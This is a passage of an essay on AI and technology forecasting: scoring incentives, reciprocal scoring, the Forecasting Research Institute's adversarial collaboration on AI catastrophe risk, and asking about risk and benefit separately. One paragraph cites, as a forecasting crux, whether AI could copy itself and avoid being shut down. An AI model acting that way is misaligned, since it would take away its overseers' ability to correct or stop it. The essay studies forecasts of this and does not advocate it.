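Many public forecasts are too vague to correct. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?*, Tetlock says that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Well-known forecasters have little reason to be more precise, because they could lose status if they are wrong.

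A public record of numerical forecasts would give forecasters a reason to correct for their enthusiasm. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 breakthroughs predicted by *MIT Technology Review* and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. It suggests that a lack of accountability may explain the poor result, though the technologies may also have needed more time. It also compares this 10% success rate unfavourably with Kahn and Wiener's, but that is unfair to the magazine, because the innovations Kahn and Wiener predicted only had to exist to count as successes.

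A forecasting record is more useful if it separates types of question. Averaged over all subjects, the 2022 tournament's domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but the domain experts forecast AI better and green technology worse. In Murphy and colleagues' panel, the median expert expects that by 2030 AI will use 7% of US electricity and assist with 18% of working hours. Scoring such questions separately from benchmark questions would show whether people who forecast AI's abilities well also forecast its use well.

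However, separate records take a long time to build. Suppose one forecaster's true average Brier score is 0.05 better than another's, and the difference between them on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.25. Both must answer (2 × 0.25 / 0.05)² = 100 independent questions before the average difference reaches twice its standard error. The AI Digest survey had five benchmark questions for the whole year.

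A contest that pays only the winner also encourages forecasters to exaggerate, and their answers will look like enthusiasm. If 100 forecasters all think an event has a 30% chance and all say so, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a single prize drawn among them. Someone who says 100% instead wins outright if the event happens, so they have a 30% chance of winning. Paying everyone according to their Brier score removes the incentive to exaggerate.

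Paying forecasters for accuracy can't help much when nobody will be able to check their forecasts for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. One alternative is to reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned forecasters to this method or to ordinary scoring on questions with checkable answers. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

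Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers should work if thinking carefully about the question is the best way to guess what other careful people will say. But if the whole group shares an enthusiasm, a forecaster earns more by repeating it than by correcting for it. People can also misjudge their peers, as the experts in the digital minds survey did.

### Having opposing forecasters work together

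After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why worried and unworried forecasters disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about one. A catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, which were questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100.

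| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

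Eight weeks of argument barely changed either group's estimates. The worried participants' estimates fell slightly, but three of the six who lowered theirs said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding was probably not the obstacle, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

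The two groups gave nearly the same probability that powerful AI will exist by 2100, so correcting anyone's enthusiasm on that point would hardly narrow the gap. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, the medians imply that the chance of one once such AI exists is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried participants. They disagreed about how quickly AI would then go far beyond human abilities and how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

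One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind among trusted people would be a sign of new evidence, though it could also be deference.

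The project had only 22 participants, and staff of its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the worried ones. People recruited for their strong disagreement may also be harder to persuade than others. But modest results are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% no, and 41% that it was complicated.

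Later attempts have looked for points of agreement instead of trying to change minds. In November 2025, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027* wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI's effects to be gradual, like those of earlier technologies. The article describes the two teams' different expectations for the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

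Forecasts from a neutral crowd could help settle disagreements between optimists and pessimists. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared people who expected the US defence department's relationship with Silicon Valley to improve with people who didn't. The optimists forecast higher revenue for big technology companies and larger military contracts, but a separate crowd of forecasters agreed more with the pessimists on both. Even if the two groups accepted the crowd's revenue forecast, they would interpret it differently, because nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger technology industry would improve the relationship and none of the pessimists did. A crowd can also be wrong, as the superforecasters were about the Olympiad.

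### Asking about benefit and risk separately

If liking a technology makes it seem safer, an interviewer could ask about its dangers and benefits at different times and give people time to think. The evidence that extra time helps is modest. In a small experiment by Finucane and colleagues, the link between judged risk and judged benefit was weaker among students who weren't rushed than among those with a deadline. That suggests avoiding quick ratings in long questionnaires, but the students rated familiar hazards such as cars, so the result may not apply to AI.

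Asking about risk and benefit separately has less support. Skagerlund and colleagues found almost the same correlation between the two ratings whether the same people gave both or different people gave each. Using different people prevents anyone from adjusting one rating to match the other, but it can't remove a feeling that both groups share. The correlation was also calculated across activities, not people, so it provides little evidence about whether separate questions would change an individual enthusiast's answer.

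Asking for the probability of a specific accident, instead of a rating from safe to dangerous, would at least stop people from subtracting the benefits before they answer. But people without training are very bad at estimating the probabilities of rare events. When Karger's team asked college graduates about existential risk from AI, the format of the question changed the answers far more than liking a technology changed any rating in the experiments on risk and benefit.
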